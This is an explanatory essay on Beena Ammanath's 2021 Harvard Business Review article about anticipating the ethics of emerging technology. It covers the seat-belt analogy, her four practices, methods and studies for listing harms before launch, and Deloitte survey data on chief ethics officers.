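# Beena Ammanath's Harvard Business Review article on anticipating the ethics of new technology

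## What the article says, who wrote it and who read it

Beena Ammanath, an executive at the consulting firm Deloitte, published the management advice article "Thinking Through the Ethics of New Tech…Before There's a Problem" in *Harvard Business Review* in November 2021. It covers emerging technology, meaning digital technology such as AI, virtual reality or blockchain that is still developing quickly and whose effects on people are not yet well known. Companies tend to think about the ethics of such technology after it has spread, and Ammanath argues that they can prepare sooner.

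This account of the article is based on published commentary, not the article itself. The main source is a one-page summary in the sixth *State of AI Ethics Report* (Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues, 2022), produced at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that works to spread knowledge of AI ethics.

### Beena Ammanath

Ammanath is a computer scientist by training who came to ethics from industry. Her Deloitte profile, *Beena Ammanath*, lists General Electric, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Thomson Reuters, British Telecom, Bank of America, E*Trade and several startups among the companies she has worked with. She launched Deloitte's AI Institute in 2020, according to a profile by The Female Quotient, a company that promotes women in business.

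In the same year, Ammanath put her name to *Ethics by Design* (2020), a paper on building ethics into technology that the World Economic Forum prepared with Deloitte and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. She was therefore already working on the theme a year before the article. The paper presents Deloitte's "Trustworthy & Ethical Tech" service as an example of good practice. Readers should know that Deloitte, her employer, sells help with the problem she writes about, though that doesn't make her advice wrong.

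Ammanath's titles at Deloitte have included Global Trustworthy AI Leader and Technology Trust Ethics Leader, according to Thinkers50, which ranks management writers. Thinkers50 put her in its "Radar" class for 2025. She founded Humans for AI, a non-profit that tries to demystify AI and bring a wider range of people into the field, and has served on the board of AnitaB.org, which supports women in technology. She has written two books, *Trustworthy AI* (2022) and *Zero Latency Leadership* (2023).

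As of late 2026, Ammanath is still Executive Director of the Global Deloitte AI Institute and also runs the firm's AI Academy and AI Incubator. An older Deloitte profile listed her as leading "Trustworthy Tech Ethics". The current profile doesn't include that role, though she may well still do that work. Her session at the CES trade show in January 2026 was about how businesses use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to run more smoothly and cut costs.

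### The argument and the seat belt

Ammanath starts from a pattern in which a new technology quickly becomes part of everyday life and society deals with the ethical problems only afterwards. According to Gupta and colleagues, she asks readers to imagine the opposite order. She uses the example of the car, which got safety features such as the seat belt only many years after it was introduced. Earlier seat belts would have saved many lives. In her view, AI is now at a similar point.

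The road safety record is good enough to test the illustration. Some Americans were using lap belts by 1960. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that vehicle safety technology of every kind saved 115 lives that year, while 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the first federal safety standards took effect in 1968. The government also began requiring belts in new cars that year. In 1984 New York became the first state to make people wear them, though only in the front seats. At least eight years therefore passed between a usable belt and a rule that new cars must have one, and another sixteen before the first law requiring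 people to wear it.

NHTSA estimates that seat belts saved 374,276 lives from 1975 through 2017, including 14,955 in 2017. Global NCAP, an international car safety body, cites an NHTSA estimate of more than 330,000 lives saved by belts from 1960 through 2012, over half of the 613,501 that Kahane credits to all vehicle safety technologies. These two belt estimates cover overlapping years and cannot be added together. NHTSA's figure of 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 through 2019 covers every federal vehicle standard, including those for brakes and air bags.

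All of these are estimates from models, since nobody can count the people who would have died without belts. A belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by 45%. So, in simplified form, if 55 belted front-seat occupants die in a year, about 100 would have died without belts, and the belts saved the other 45.

If everyone who died on the road in 1960 had been wearing a modern seat belt, and it had cut their risk of dying by 45%, more than 12,000 lives would have been saved that year. The lap belts of the time protected people less well, so the real figure would have been lower, but surely still in the thousands. Ammanath is plainly right on the narrow point that seat belts would have saved many lives if they had come earlier.

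The seat belt story may not have much to do with foresight. In 1960, people already knew that car crashes killed, and seat belts were already on sale. People lacked the will to fit belts, require them and wear them, and some still do. NHTSA found that 91.3% of Americans used belts in 2025, yet nearly half of the people who died in passenger vehicles in 2024, and whose belt use was known, were not wearing one. The seat belt is a strong argument for acting early on a harm everyone already recognizes, but it doesn't help with harms nobody has thought of.

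Other parts of car history fit that harder problem better, and NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades* covers two of them. Early air bags saved lives, but they also injured or killed some of the people they were supposed to protect, especially women and children, and engineers had to redesign them. This was an unintended consequence, meaning an effect that a technology's makers did not aim for, whether or not they could have foreseen it. With backup cameras, safety experts first thought that drivers were hitting people because they couldn't see directly behind the car. They needed accident data to learn that many victims had come into the car's path from the side, and the cameras now show a wider view.

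Ammanath seems aware that the effects of new technology are hard to predict. In her introduction to an anthology of *Harvard Business Review*'s technology articles, released by the magazine's publishing arm in October 2022, she asked who could have foreseen the rapid and permanent move to remote work, and who can now truly foresee its long-term effects. The same doubt applies to anticipatory ethics, the study of a technology's likely moral problems before it is in wide use. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that "our ability to predict complex social phenomena is, on the whole, not great", but defends the attempt because a new technology may do serious damage while society is still working out a response.

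### The four practices

Ammanath's advice to firms comes down to four practices.

1. **Bring in specialists.** A firm should involve domain experts, meaning people who know the field in which the technology will operate. For a hospital system that might be a ward nurse, who can spot trouble that a software engineer would walk past.
2. **Pause before deploying for quick gains.** A firm should not hurry a technology out because it seems to offer an immediate benefit. The severe consequences may come later, when the benefit is already in the accounts.
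3. **Assign accountability across the technology's life.** Different people should answer for different stages, from design through release to daily use. Otherwise a problem that appears after launch can easily belong to nobody.
4. **Give a senior leader the responsibility.** Someone in a leadership position should take on the ethics of technology as a core part of the job. The duty then has a permanent owner with some standing in the firm.

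All four recommendations concern how a firm organises the work, including who is involved, when to stop and who is responsible for what. None of them is a technique for finding harms, so a firm could adopt all four and still be unsure how its specialists should begin.

The seat belt example also supports some of the practices better than others. The long wait between the first lap belts and the first law on wearing them was a failure of responsibility, which is a reason to name people who must act. The example supports pausing less clearly, because seat belts needed to spread faster, and people would have died if a carmaker had held them back for further study.

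### The articles with Reid Blackman

Ammanath wrote four other articles for the magazine, one from 2021 and three from 2022, with Reid Blackman, the founder of the ethical risk consultancy Virtue. These articles cover some of what the list leaves open. Blackman includes all four among his own works in *Publications*.

The 2021 article, "Everyone in Your Organization Needs to Understand AI Ethics", is about educating staff. According to a summary by Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, Blackman and Ammanath pick out three groups who lack a proper view of the risks: the procurement officers who buy AI, the executives and the technical teams. Their plan has six steps. A firm should

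- remove fear by teaching the basics of AI;
- use examples from its own industry;
- connect the training to values it has already stated;
- write policies that people can act on;
- win over influential staff across the business;
- make the education a habit.

This article usefully widens the advice to ordinary employees, while the solo article focuses on specialists, named stakeholders and a leader. I think the procurement officers matter most at any firm that buys all its AI from others, because the purchase may be its only chance to refuse a bad system.

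"Ethics and AI: 3 Conversations Companies Need to Have" (2022) is about discussion inside the company. A chapter by Blackman and Ammanath, in *Take Action to Mitigate Ethical Risks*, probably reprints it under a new title. They begin the chapter by observing that everyone already agrees that biased, opaque or privacy-violating AI is bad, and that senior leaders ask what to do about it. They call quick action admirable, but warn that machine learning and ethics are both complicated, and more so where they meet. Ammanath's solo article warns against launching a technology in haste, and here she and Blackman give a similar warning about hasty remedies.

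The remaining two are "Building Transparency into AI Projects" and "When — and Why — You Should Explain How Your AI Works", both from 2022. In *Trustworthy AI*, her short account of the book, Ammanath distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency concerns how a firm uses AI. For example, a customer on the phone should know if the voice at the other end is a machine. Explainability concerns how the system works, and whether someone can explain it to a person who isn't a data scientist. With these two articles, the advice moves from who should be responsible to what they should check. The "when" in the second title is a sensible limit, since it implies that a firm does not owe the same explanation in every case.

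### Who took the article up

The fullest published response is the Montreal summary, in which Gupta and colleagues call the advice a "great starting point" for organisations that are struggling to turn ethical principles into practice and want some early wins. They add that pausing to think will fail if staff bonuses depend on user numbers or sales. The praise is modest. The summary is one of nine short ones in its chapter, and the same phrase describes a *Forbes* article with a six-part model of responsible AI a page or two earlier.

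We Count, a project at an inclusive design centre in Canada, catalogued the article under the title *Thinking Through the Ethics of New Tech … Before There's a Problem*. The cataloguers rated its readability "intermediate" and tagged it with business, bias, ethics and design methods, among other topics. Their one-sentence description calls it an interesting question whether people can address problems with new technology before they happen, but doesn't evaluate Ammanath's answer.

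*Harvard Business Review* reused Ammanath's work with Blackman as chapter 18, on ethical risk, of the *HBR Guide to AI Basics for Managers*. This is evidence of an editor's confidence in their companion article, but not in the article she wrote alone. Her solo article is also absent from Harvard Business Review's *The Year in Tech, 2023*, an anthology she introduced, though that collection has only a dozen pieces and leaves out nearly everything the magazine published.

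There is even less evidence that academics and teachers have used the article. Searches of two large archives of research papers and of the open web found no paper or course syllabus that cites it. The searches did not include a citation index, so a few citations may exist. *Harvard Business Review* has a large readership, and many managers may have read the article and even acted on it, but the magazine's circulation is not evidence that any of them did.

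## How to look for harms before launch

Ammanath's first two practices are bringing in specialists and pausing. To turn them into a procedure, a firm needs a list of possible harms and a decision that the list will inform. Gupta and colleagues mention neither in their summary of her article, so a firm has to get both elsewhere.

Parmar and Martin (2021) supply several of them in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Designing Ethical Technology Requires Systems for Anticipation and Resilience*. They use "anticipation" to mean catching the errors a firm can foresee, and "resilience" to mean recovering quickly from the ones it can't. Philip Brey's 2012 method, "anticipatory technology ethics", is a way to build the list itself. Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*.

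### A procedure in seven steps

An invented example shows how a firm could combine the advice. The firm is about to sell clinics a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that the clinics can double-book those slots.

1. Decide what success means. This step comes from Parmar and Martin, who want leaders to set values such as fairness and transparency alongside the business goal. The program should fill empty slots, but not by making the poorest patients wait longest.
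2. Bring in people who know the setting. This is Ammanath's step, and here it means receptionists and nurses. Parmar and Martin give a reason to go further. A school buys software that detects cheating, but the students and their families live with its verdicts. By the same logic, the clinic firm should hear from patients.
3. List the bad outcomes. Parmar and Martin suggest a running log of mistakes that AI has already made, and Brey's method adds a checklist of values that a technology might damage.
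4. Ask some of the team to attack the plan. Parmar and Martin take this from software development, where one group tries to break what another has built. They warn that people otherwise keep quiet about risks, especially in teams with little trust.
5. Rank the list. Brey's method weighs how much each harm matters and how likely it is.
6. Pause and decide. The pause is Ammanath's. Parmar and Martin add the condition that a product must pass a test before it moves to the next stage, as a drug must pass each clinical trial.
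7. Prepare for harms that the list missed. Parmar and Martin would treat the product as a permanent trial version, with a way for people to appeal against its decisions and rewards for outsiders who report errors.

In the third step, a team following Brey's method looks at a technology on three levels: the technique, the products built on it and the particular uses of those products. In the clinic example, the technique is prediction from patient records, which could expose private information. The product is the booking program, and a receptionist who sees a patient's "unreliable" score might treat that patient worse. The use is double booking, which makes one patient wait when both turn up.

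Each harm on the list should be specific enough for someone to fix. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, told teams studying a chatbot that "mental health" was too vague, while a sycophantic relationship with the chatbot was something a developer could work on. The list should also be long, and a team that stops at five harms has probably stopped too soon. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) draws on eight workshops in which 45 practitioners, including developers, auditors, psychology researchers and advocates for vulnerable people, came up with 244 distinct risks of chatbot companions, or about 30 per workshop.

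The company then has to use the list to decide whether to launch the product, fix and retest it, release it on a small scale or drop it. It helps to write down in advance which test result would stop the launch. Parmar and Martin suggest measuring how much the training data differ from the data the system will process in use. The clinic firm could run its program on last year's records from a clinic whose data weren't used in training. If the program double-books poor patients far more often than others, the firm would delay the launch.

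Parmar and Martin also want these conversations to start early in development and happen again at key points. A pause the week before launch is better than none, but by then the firm has signed contracts and built most of the product.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The main objection in principle is that no procedure can list harms that nobody can yet foresee. In 1980 David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are plain, the technology is hard to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his wording, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) calls the early difficulty a knowledge problem and the late one a power problem.

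Before launch, the clinic firm could rewrite its booking rule in an afternoon, but it has no evidence then that the rule hurts anyone. Two years later, it might have strong evidence of harm, but several hundred clinics might also have arranged their staffing around the rule, which would make it harder to change. Seat belts were an easier case because everyone already knew that crashes killed people.

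Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and he favoured controls that adapt as evidence comes in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to address it: keep regulation flexible, or study a technology's possible futures as early as possible. But building flexibility into a product also takes foresight, as *Ethics Readiness of Technology* points out, because someone has to guess which part will need changing.

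The dilemma also lumps together different kinds of ignorance. According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), it identifies a problem of timing without explaining why people lack the knowledge. Sometimes they lack it because nobody asked. A receptionist may already know that many patients miss appointments because the bus runs late, and the firm can find that out by asking. But no receptionist knows how patients will behave after five years of double booking. Ammanath's specialists are a good remedy for the first kind of ignorance but not the second.

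In an essay on anticipatory ethics for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar offers a way to respond to the dilemma. He proposes asking which features of a system would make a particular harm or benefit more likely, given the institutions that exist now, rather than trying to predict how a technology will turn out overall. He also limits the exercise to plausible extensions of current systems, which he describes as within the "technological horizon". The clinic program is well within that horizon.

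Lazar describes several ways such work can go wrong. One is by adding to hype, because an ethicist who worries about what a powerful AI system will do has to assume that it will be powerful, which is also what its sellers want people to believe. Lazar thinks critics make too much of this, since an ethicist can ask what would happen if a system were powerful without claiming that it will be. He is more troubled by a narrow focus on the worst outcomes, which gives no guidance for the likelier futures where the worst doesn't happen but society still changes permanently. He also warns against predicting effects from the technology alone, as some writers did when they expected AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions.

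The warning about focusing on worst outcomes is probably the most useful for a product team. A team that spends a whole afternoon discussing how hackers could seize the booking program may never consider harms in the waiting room.

Lazar's example of success is early research showing that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities. The harm has so far been smaller than readers of that research might have feared, and he credits the warnings. He may well be right, but the fears may also have been too high from the start, and we can't observe what would have happened without the warnings.

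### Why people don't look

A foreseeable harm can still be missed if nobody tries to foresee it. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with 20 computer science researchers at ten North American institutions. The team sorted the answers into themes. Half of the interviewees were professors, and the rest were doctoral students or postdocs. All had some industry experience, and 18 had seen their own work have unintended consequences.

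All 20 said that researchers should think about such consequences, but they did so only when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required a statement, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they spent too little time on it and four said they spent none. One had released a demo expecting few visitors, received more than a million hostile inputs, and spent nights repairing the system.

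Do and colleagues found these main obstacles:

- The researchers had no formal method. None of them used the card sets and other tools that already exist, and several wanted a checklist or a collection of past failures.
- They were under pressure to publish quickly, and thinking about consequences slowed them down.
- They had few collaborators from different backgrounds who might have spotted what they missed.

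Some also believed that their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that the university ethics board would catch it, though such boards protect the participants in a study, not society at large. Twenty academics don't represent the staff of technology firms. Still, the obstacles fit Ammanath's advice rather well, because she recommends moving more slowly and involving more people who know the setting.

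Having a method may not be enough. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed a technology organisation that already had templates, training and a governance team for responsible AI. One data scientist still skipped the fairness section of a template, and one team filled in its forms afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

### Tests of exercises and AI tools

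Nahar and colleagues then tried a remedy on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in AI ethics. Each completed one part of Microsoft's responsible AI template unaided, for a project of their own, and then another part with the help of two AI-written stories of harm. Some got ordinary stories, while others got "sticky" ones, which the researchers designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, a maintenance system neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it.

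People who read sticky stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. These ratios are probably so large partly because the ordinary stories achieved so little. However, 89% of the sticky stories passed a check for relevance to the product, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones.

Govers and colleagues tested group exercises, with and without an AI assistant, in ten workshops with 54 people. In the Futures Wheel, a team imagines that a product has become common, asks what would happen next, and then what would follow from each answer. In Empathy Mapping, the team works out what a particular person affected by the product would see, hear, think and feel. In the first case, a chatbot companion, both exercises worked clearly better than free-form brainstorming, so the researchers used only these two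 for the other case, an AI system for allocating donor kidneys.

| What the teams listed | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion: risks | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot companion: remedies | 78 | 54 |
| Kidney allocation: risks | 46 | 42 |
| Kidney allocation: remedies | 59 | 29 |

Teams using AI found 20% more risks for the chatbot and about 10% more for the kidney system. Raters also judged the chatbot risks more plausible and more severe when teams had AI help, but saw no such gain for the kidney system. Each combination of product, method and AI use apparently had only one workshop, so a single talkative group could account for much of the difference. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1 in the summer of 2025, and today's far stronger models might do better on a medical case.

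The workshops also suggest letting people think of risks before bringing in the AI. Participants preferred to work this way, asking the AI when they got stuck. The risks they thought of themselves tended to concern whole systems and the long term, while the AI mostly proposed faults in the model. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short, which is another reason not to leave the exercise until the week of the launch.

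In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a tool close to the log of past mistakes that Parmar and Martin recommend. It compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents and shows the most relevant ones. For an email marketing product, it found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. An AI judge preferred the tool's suggestions to those of a plain text-matching system in 212 of 246 comparisons, although the same AI model had supplied the relevance scores used to train the tool. After using it, 21 people rated their own risk plans higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, so another hour of thinking might have had the same effect.

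Cheaper aids may also help. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) made 24 cards that set values against harms, surveyed 30 designers and interviewed 12. The designers found the cards clear and valuable, but this doesn't show that they found more harms. They disliked having to leave their usual software to use the first version, so the researchers moved it into a shared online whiteboard. *Farsight* (2024) tested how well people could identify harms unaided after practising with a tool that helps them do so. On average, they listed 2.42 more harms after using the full tool and 3.00 more after using a lighter version, but the severity and likelihood of the harms did not change.

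These tests are encouraging about how many harms people can list. But they measured only the harms people wrote down, or people's opinions of their own plans, and didn't follow any product to see whether fewer people got hurt.

### Bonuses and the cost of a pause

The clinic example shows why that gap matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pause costs the firm $200,000 and the harm it fears would cost $5 million. The pause saves money if it cuts the chance of harm by more than 4 percentage points ($200,000 divided by $5 million). Cutting the chance from 10% to 5% would save an expected $250,000 and leave the firm $50,000 ahead, but cutting it only to 7% would save $150,000, so the firm would do better to launch.

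A pause reduces the chance of harm only if the team finds the problem and fixes it. If the chance of harm is 10%, the team has a 50% chance of finding the problem, and its fix works 80% of the time, then the pause cuts the chance of harm by 4 percentage points (10% × 0.5 × 0.8), and the firm breaks even. The 50% figure is the least certain, because none of these tests measured how often an exercise finds the harm that later happens.

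Even when the overall calculation favours a pause, the person who decides may be weighing different things, which is why Gupta and colleagues warn about bonuses that depend on user numbers or sales. Such targets are key performance indicators (KPIs), measures that a firm uses to judge staff or teams and often to set their pay.

Suppose the manager of the clinic product would lose a $30,000 bonus by pausing, but would bear none of the $5 million loss if the harm happened. That manager has a reason to launch however much the pause would cut the risk. If the pause would cut the chance of harm by 5 percentage points, the firm would have to threaten a penalty of more than $600,000 for the harm to outweigh the bonus. It is far cheaper to move the sales target whenever a product fails its test, so that pausing costs the manager nothing.

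The firm itself can be in the manager's position. If patients would bear $4 million of the harm and the firm only $1 million, a pause would have to cut the risk by 20 percentage points, rather than 4, for the firm to break even. The firm would lose money on a pause that cut the risk from 10% to 5%, even though the pause would be worth more than it cost when patients' losses are included.

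## Deciding who is accountable and giving a senior leader the job

A manager who would lose a bonus by delaying the clinic program should not decide alone whether to delay it. Ammanath's last two practices, naming people accountable for each stage and making a senior leader responsible for ethics, address who else should be involved in such decisions.

### Naming someone for each stage

For the invented clinic program, the firm could start with a list like this one.

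| Stage | Who answers | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Product manager | Whether the goal is fair to patients as well as useful to clinics |
| Building | Lead data scientist | Whether the predictions are as accurate for poor patients as for others |
| Release | Head of product | Whether the program passed its test |
| Daily use | Head of customer support | Complaints, appeals and regular checks on who gets double-booked |

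Daily use is the easiest stage to neglect, because by then the engineers have usually moved on to another product. The start is easy to neglect too. Deloitte's *Leadership, governance, and workforce decision-making about ethical AI* (2024) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at US firms. Nearly all (98%) said their firm assessed the ethics of AI at some stage, but only 49% said it did so before development began and 53% after launch, compared with 69% during building and 76% around testing and release.

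A larger survey, in the first edition of Deloitte's *State of Ethics and Trust in Technology* (2022), also found that companies paid less attention to technology already in use. In that survey, 48% of respondents said their company had a board or process for reviewing the ethics of all proposed technology, and 40% said it had one for all existing technology. Technology review boards in general were far more common, at 79%. In the 2023 edition, 56% of firms had no ethics review for new technology, and the same share had none for existing technology. The gap between new and existing technology may have closed, or the survey questions may have differed.

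One weakness of a list of names is that some harms cross from one stage to another. Suppose the data scientist trains the program on records from wealthy suburbs, and two years later it starts double-booking the wrong patients in a poor district. The complaints go to the head of customer support, who can't retrain the program, and never reach the data scientist, who could. Both may have done their jobs well, but somebody above them has to connect the two, which is a good reason for adding a senior leader.

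The other weakness is that people change jobs. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers about ethics inside their companies, and many described frequent reorganisations. One had three bosses in three months while interning on ethics work at a large company. A firm would do better to attach each duty to a job rather than a person, and to make handing over the duty part of leaving that job.

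### What the senior leader needs

Such a leader is usually called a chief ethics officer, though Ammanath's advice doesn't depend on the title. An existing executive could take on the duty, provided it was a core part of the job and not an extra task to drop when work got busy. Minevich and Rossi (2021) had made a similar proposal in September 2021, two months before her article, in *Why you should hire a chief AI ethics officer*. They said that the role was already spreading among leading companies. Mark Minevich advised Boston Consulting Group, and Francesca Rossi led work on AI ethics at IBM.

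The first edition of Deloitte's report, which has a foreword by Ammanath and a colleague, gives four conditions for an effective post:

- support from other executives;
- a large enough team;
- a large enough budget;
- accountability if problems arise.

At the clinic firm, executive support would mean that the chief executive sometimes sides with the ethics officer against the head of sales. The officer would also need staff to run the tests and money to pay for better data if the training data turn out to be poor.

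Accountability is harder to get right. An officer who takes the blame for every harm but can't stop a launch is a scapegoat. If the officer can stop launches but still takes the blame for harms and gets no credit for good products, they have a reason to block nearly everything, which would reverse the product manager's problem without solving it. The officer's performance review should probably cover both the harms the firm missed and the launches it delayed without good reason.

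The officer also has to understand the technology. Deloitte warned in 2022 that chief ethics officers mostly dealt with traditional problems of human behaviour. Someone who has spent a career on bribery and conflicts of interest may not know what to ask about a prediction program. One specialist Deloitte interviewed for the 2023 edition wanted officers with a mixed background in technology, ethics, policy and science.

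### What Deloitte's surveys found

For the first edition, Deloitte interviewed 19 industry specialists and used their answers to write a 51-question survey. It then surveyed 1,794 business and technical professionals who develop, manage or use emerging technology. It repeated the exercise with new samples in 2023 and 2024.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,794 | 1,717 | 1,848 |
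| Company has a chief ethics officer or similar | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| Of those, officer has enough power | 86% | 84% | 81% |
| Company uses diverse focus groups to find ethical problems | 33% | 36% | 36% |

About a quarter of respondents worked at a company with such a post, and the share hardly changed in two years. The 25% figure for 2022 comes from Deloitte's 2024 edition. It conflicts with the first edition, which says that most companies "may have" such a post, but it is more believable because it is close to the results of the two later surveys.

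Large firms are more likely to have the post. In 2023, Deloitte found it at 41% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue and 14% of smaller ones. Ammanath's fourth practice may therefore be hardest to follow at a small firm like the clinic company, where a founder might have to take on the job.

The fall from 86% to 81% is too small to show that confidence is slowly declining. The share of respondents from North America also rose from 65% to 71% between the first and third surveys. The 2024 question mentioned team size, budget and executive support, which may have made people think harder before saying yes.

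The high level of approval is also less informative than it looks, because most respondents were judging somebody else's job. An engineer, for example, may not know the ethics officer's budget. Deloitte also asked in 2024 who sets ethical standards. Only 16% of all respondents named the chief ethics officer, compared with 67% who named executive leadership and 35% who named the legal or compliance department.

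The 16% who named the chief ethics officer as someone who sets the standards is low partly because most companies have no such officer. That share is about 296 people, while 475 said their company had the post. Even if all 296 worked at those companies, nearly four in ten people with a chief ethics officer didn't name that officer. Deloitte takes the answers to mean that senior executives share the job and that the officer helps enforce and explain the standards. That may be a sensible division of labour, but the answers also fit a post with little influence.

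The surveys offer some reassurance to firms that worry employees will stop thinking about ethics once somebody else is paid to do it. In 2024, 68% of respondents with a chief ethics officer said the post made them feel more responsible for ethical decisions about technology, and only 3% said less responsible. The share who felt more responsible was also 68% in the 2022 edition. Respondents may overstate how responsible they feel, though.

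The earlier objection about bonuses applies to the officer's colleagues as much as to the product manager. Only 32% of organisations in the 2022 survey used ethics-based KPIs in performance reviews, and 35% did in 2023. One of Deloitte's examples of such a KPI is a supervisor's rating of an employee's ethical judgement from 1 to 5. Another is the number of ethical issues relating to an employee's product, which is treated as a behaviour to discourage. The second measure could easily backfire, because the simplest way to score well is to stop looking for problems.

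Deloitte also reports that respondents who used such KPIs said 81% of reported incidents were handled appropriately, and takes this as a sign that the KPIs help. It gives no figure for companies without them, so readers can't tell whether 81% is better than usual.

The 2024 survey of executives asked about different arrangements, so its results can't be added to the earlier series. It found that 46% said their organisation had a committee to review the ethics of AI. Yet when Deloitte asked who could decide how the organisation used AI, only 6% chose an AI review board. The most common answer, at 34%, was that only directors and more senior staff could decide. The question covered everyday use of chatbots as well as the building of AI systems, so a committee might still have a say over major products. Even so, many of these committees probably only advise. The survey also found that 27% had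 hired or planned to hire an "AI ethicist", but some of these organisations may not have hired anyone yet, and the ethicist could be a junior specialist.

All these figures are self-reported, and the firm that gathered them sells advice on the subject. They are useful evidence of how common the arrangements are, but they don't show whether companies with a chief ethics officer cause less harm than those without one.

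### Champion or publicity stunt?

Six months before Ammanath's article, Sweidan (2021) asked in *The Chief AI Ethics Officer*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, whether such an officer was a champion or a publicity stunt. The concern is ethics washing, which means using ethical language or posts to improve a firm's image without changing what it does. Some critics think companies create the post to put off regulation. Sweidan takes them seriously and says the growing dangers of AI call for better governance, not self-governance.

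Ammanath is more worried that a firm will leave ethics to one person, so she wants the officer to bring together ethics work from across the organisation. She expects the companies that appoint such an executive to lead the field. She also opposes making a general ethics officer responsible for AI ethics, since problems specific to AI could be overlooked. Deloitte's remark about officers who mostly deal with human behaviour supports this view.

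Sweidan thinks the post's success will depend mainly on the person who holds it, but interviews with people who do this work suggest that the company they work for matters more.

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a base or large office in California. The researchers use "ethics owner" for someone charged with ethical questions inside a technology firm, whatever the job title. Most of the 17 led teams or had ethics among their formal duties, though two were outspoken employees with no staff. The interviewees struggled to settle where ethics belonged in the company. It could be assigned to lawyers, product designers, researchers or the policy team, and its owner might report to the chief technical officer or the chief executive.

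The researchers describe three common beliefs in the industry that limit what ethics owners can do. One is that talented people can handle any problem, which leads companies to trust their engineers' judgement about harm and to blame an individual when something goes wrong. Another is that every problem has a technical solution. This encourages companies to look for the perfect checklist, and completing it can make the ethics work seem finished. In a later talk, reported in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), Emanuel Moss pointed out that many of the hardest social harms come from products that work exactly as intended.

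The third belief is that the market will reward the best ideas. Ethics owners who accept it, or work for people who do, tend to propose only what won't hurt profits. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a company a lot of it. This argument is strong for harms that would get the firm sued but weak for harms like the patients' losses in the clinic example, because the firm mostly doesn't pay for those.

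Metcalf and colleagues also warn that procedures can make people comfortable with danger. They cite a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which describes how NASA's engineers and managers followed their own risk procedures and gradually came to accept signs that something was wrong. An ethics officer who approves a slightly worrying product every month could come to accept warning signs in the same way. Technology companies also copy each other's responses to public scandals but rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch, so their competitors learn a lot about what looks bad but very little about what a good decision involves.

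In the 2020 talk, Moss and Jacob Metcalf suggested that ethics owners could share detailed cases of what had and hadn't worked, in regular meetings where employees speak without clearance from the press department. They also said that ethics owners need support from top leadership, and that governments could require companies that automate decisions to explain how they prevent bias. The last suggestion matters because it doesn't rely on the company's goodwill.

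Ali and colleagues found similar obstacles four years later. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who were doing or had done responsible AI work at technology companies. Four were with people who worked on machine learning without that focus. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the sample may well miss the most secretive companies.

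Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, but product managers controlled the time and money, and they resisted advice that would delay a launch. Companies judged staff on numbers such as revenue and monthly users, while the benefit of preventing a harm was hard to measure. One participant recalled being told that everything would change if the chief executive made a fairness measure one of the company's main targets. The researchers asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether they knew of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one had heard of one.

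The ethics workers had no formal authority, so they relied on persuasion and personal contacts. Some avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and talked about making a better product. They also risked their careers when they objected to something, and participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. One man who had started AI ethics work at his company left it because he expected to be the person telling teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it. He thought people in his position often weren't senior enough to make such decisions.

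His story supports Ammanath's fourth practice about as well as anything in this research. A senior leader with the chief executive's support could have delivered the bad news for him. Ali and colleagues say that ethics teams need leadership to give them resources, mandatory reviews early in development, and authority to require changes before launch. A few of their participants worked at companies that already made teams assess a product's impact at the start and sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. Participants generally viewed these arrangements favourably.

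The interviews are therefore stronger evidence against giving an ethics officer too little power than against having one at all. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade argue similarly in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that an ethics office with power is not merely symbolic. A practical test of that power would be whether the officer has ever delayed or stopped a profitable product and still had the job a year later. Outsiders can seldom apply this test because companies keep quiet about the products they drop.

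### The rise of chief AI officers

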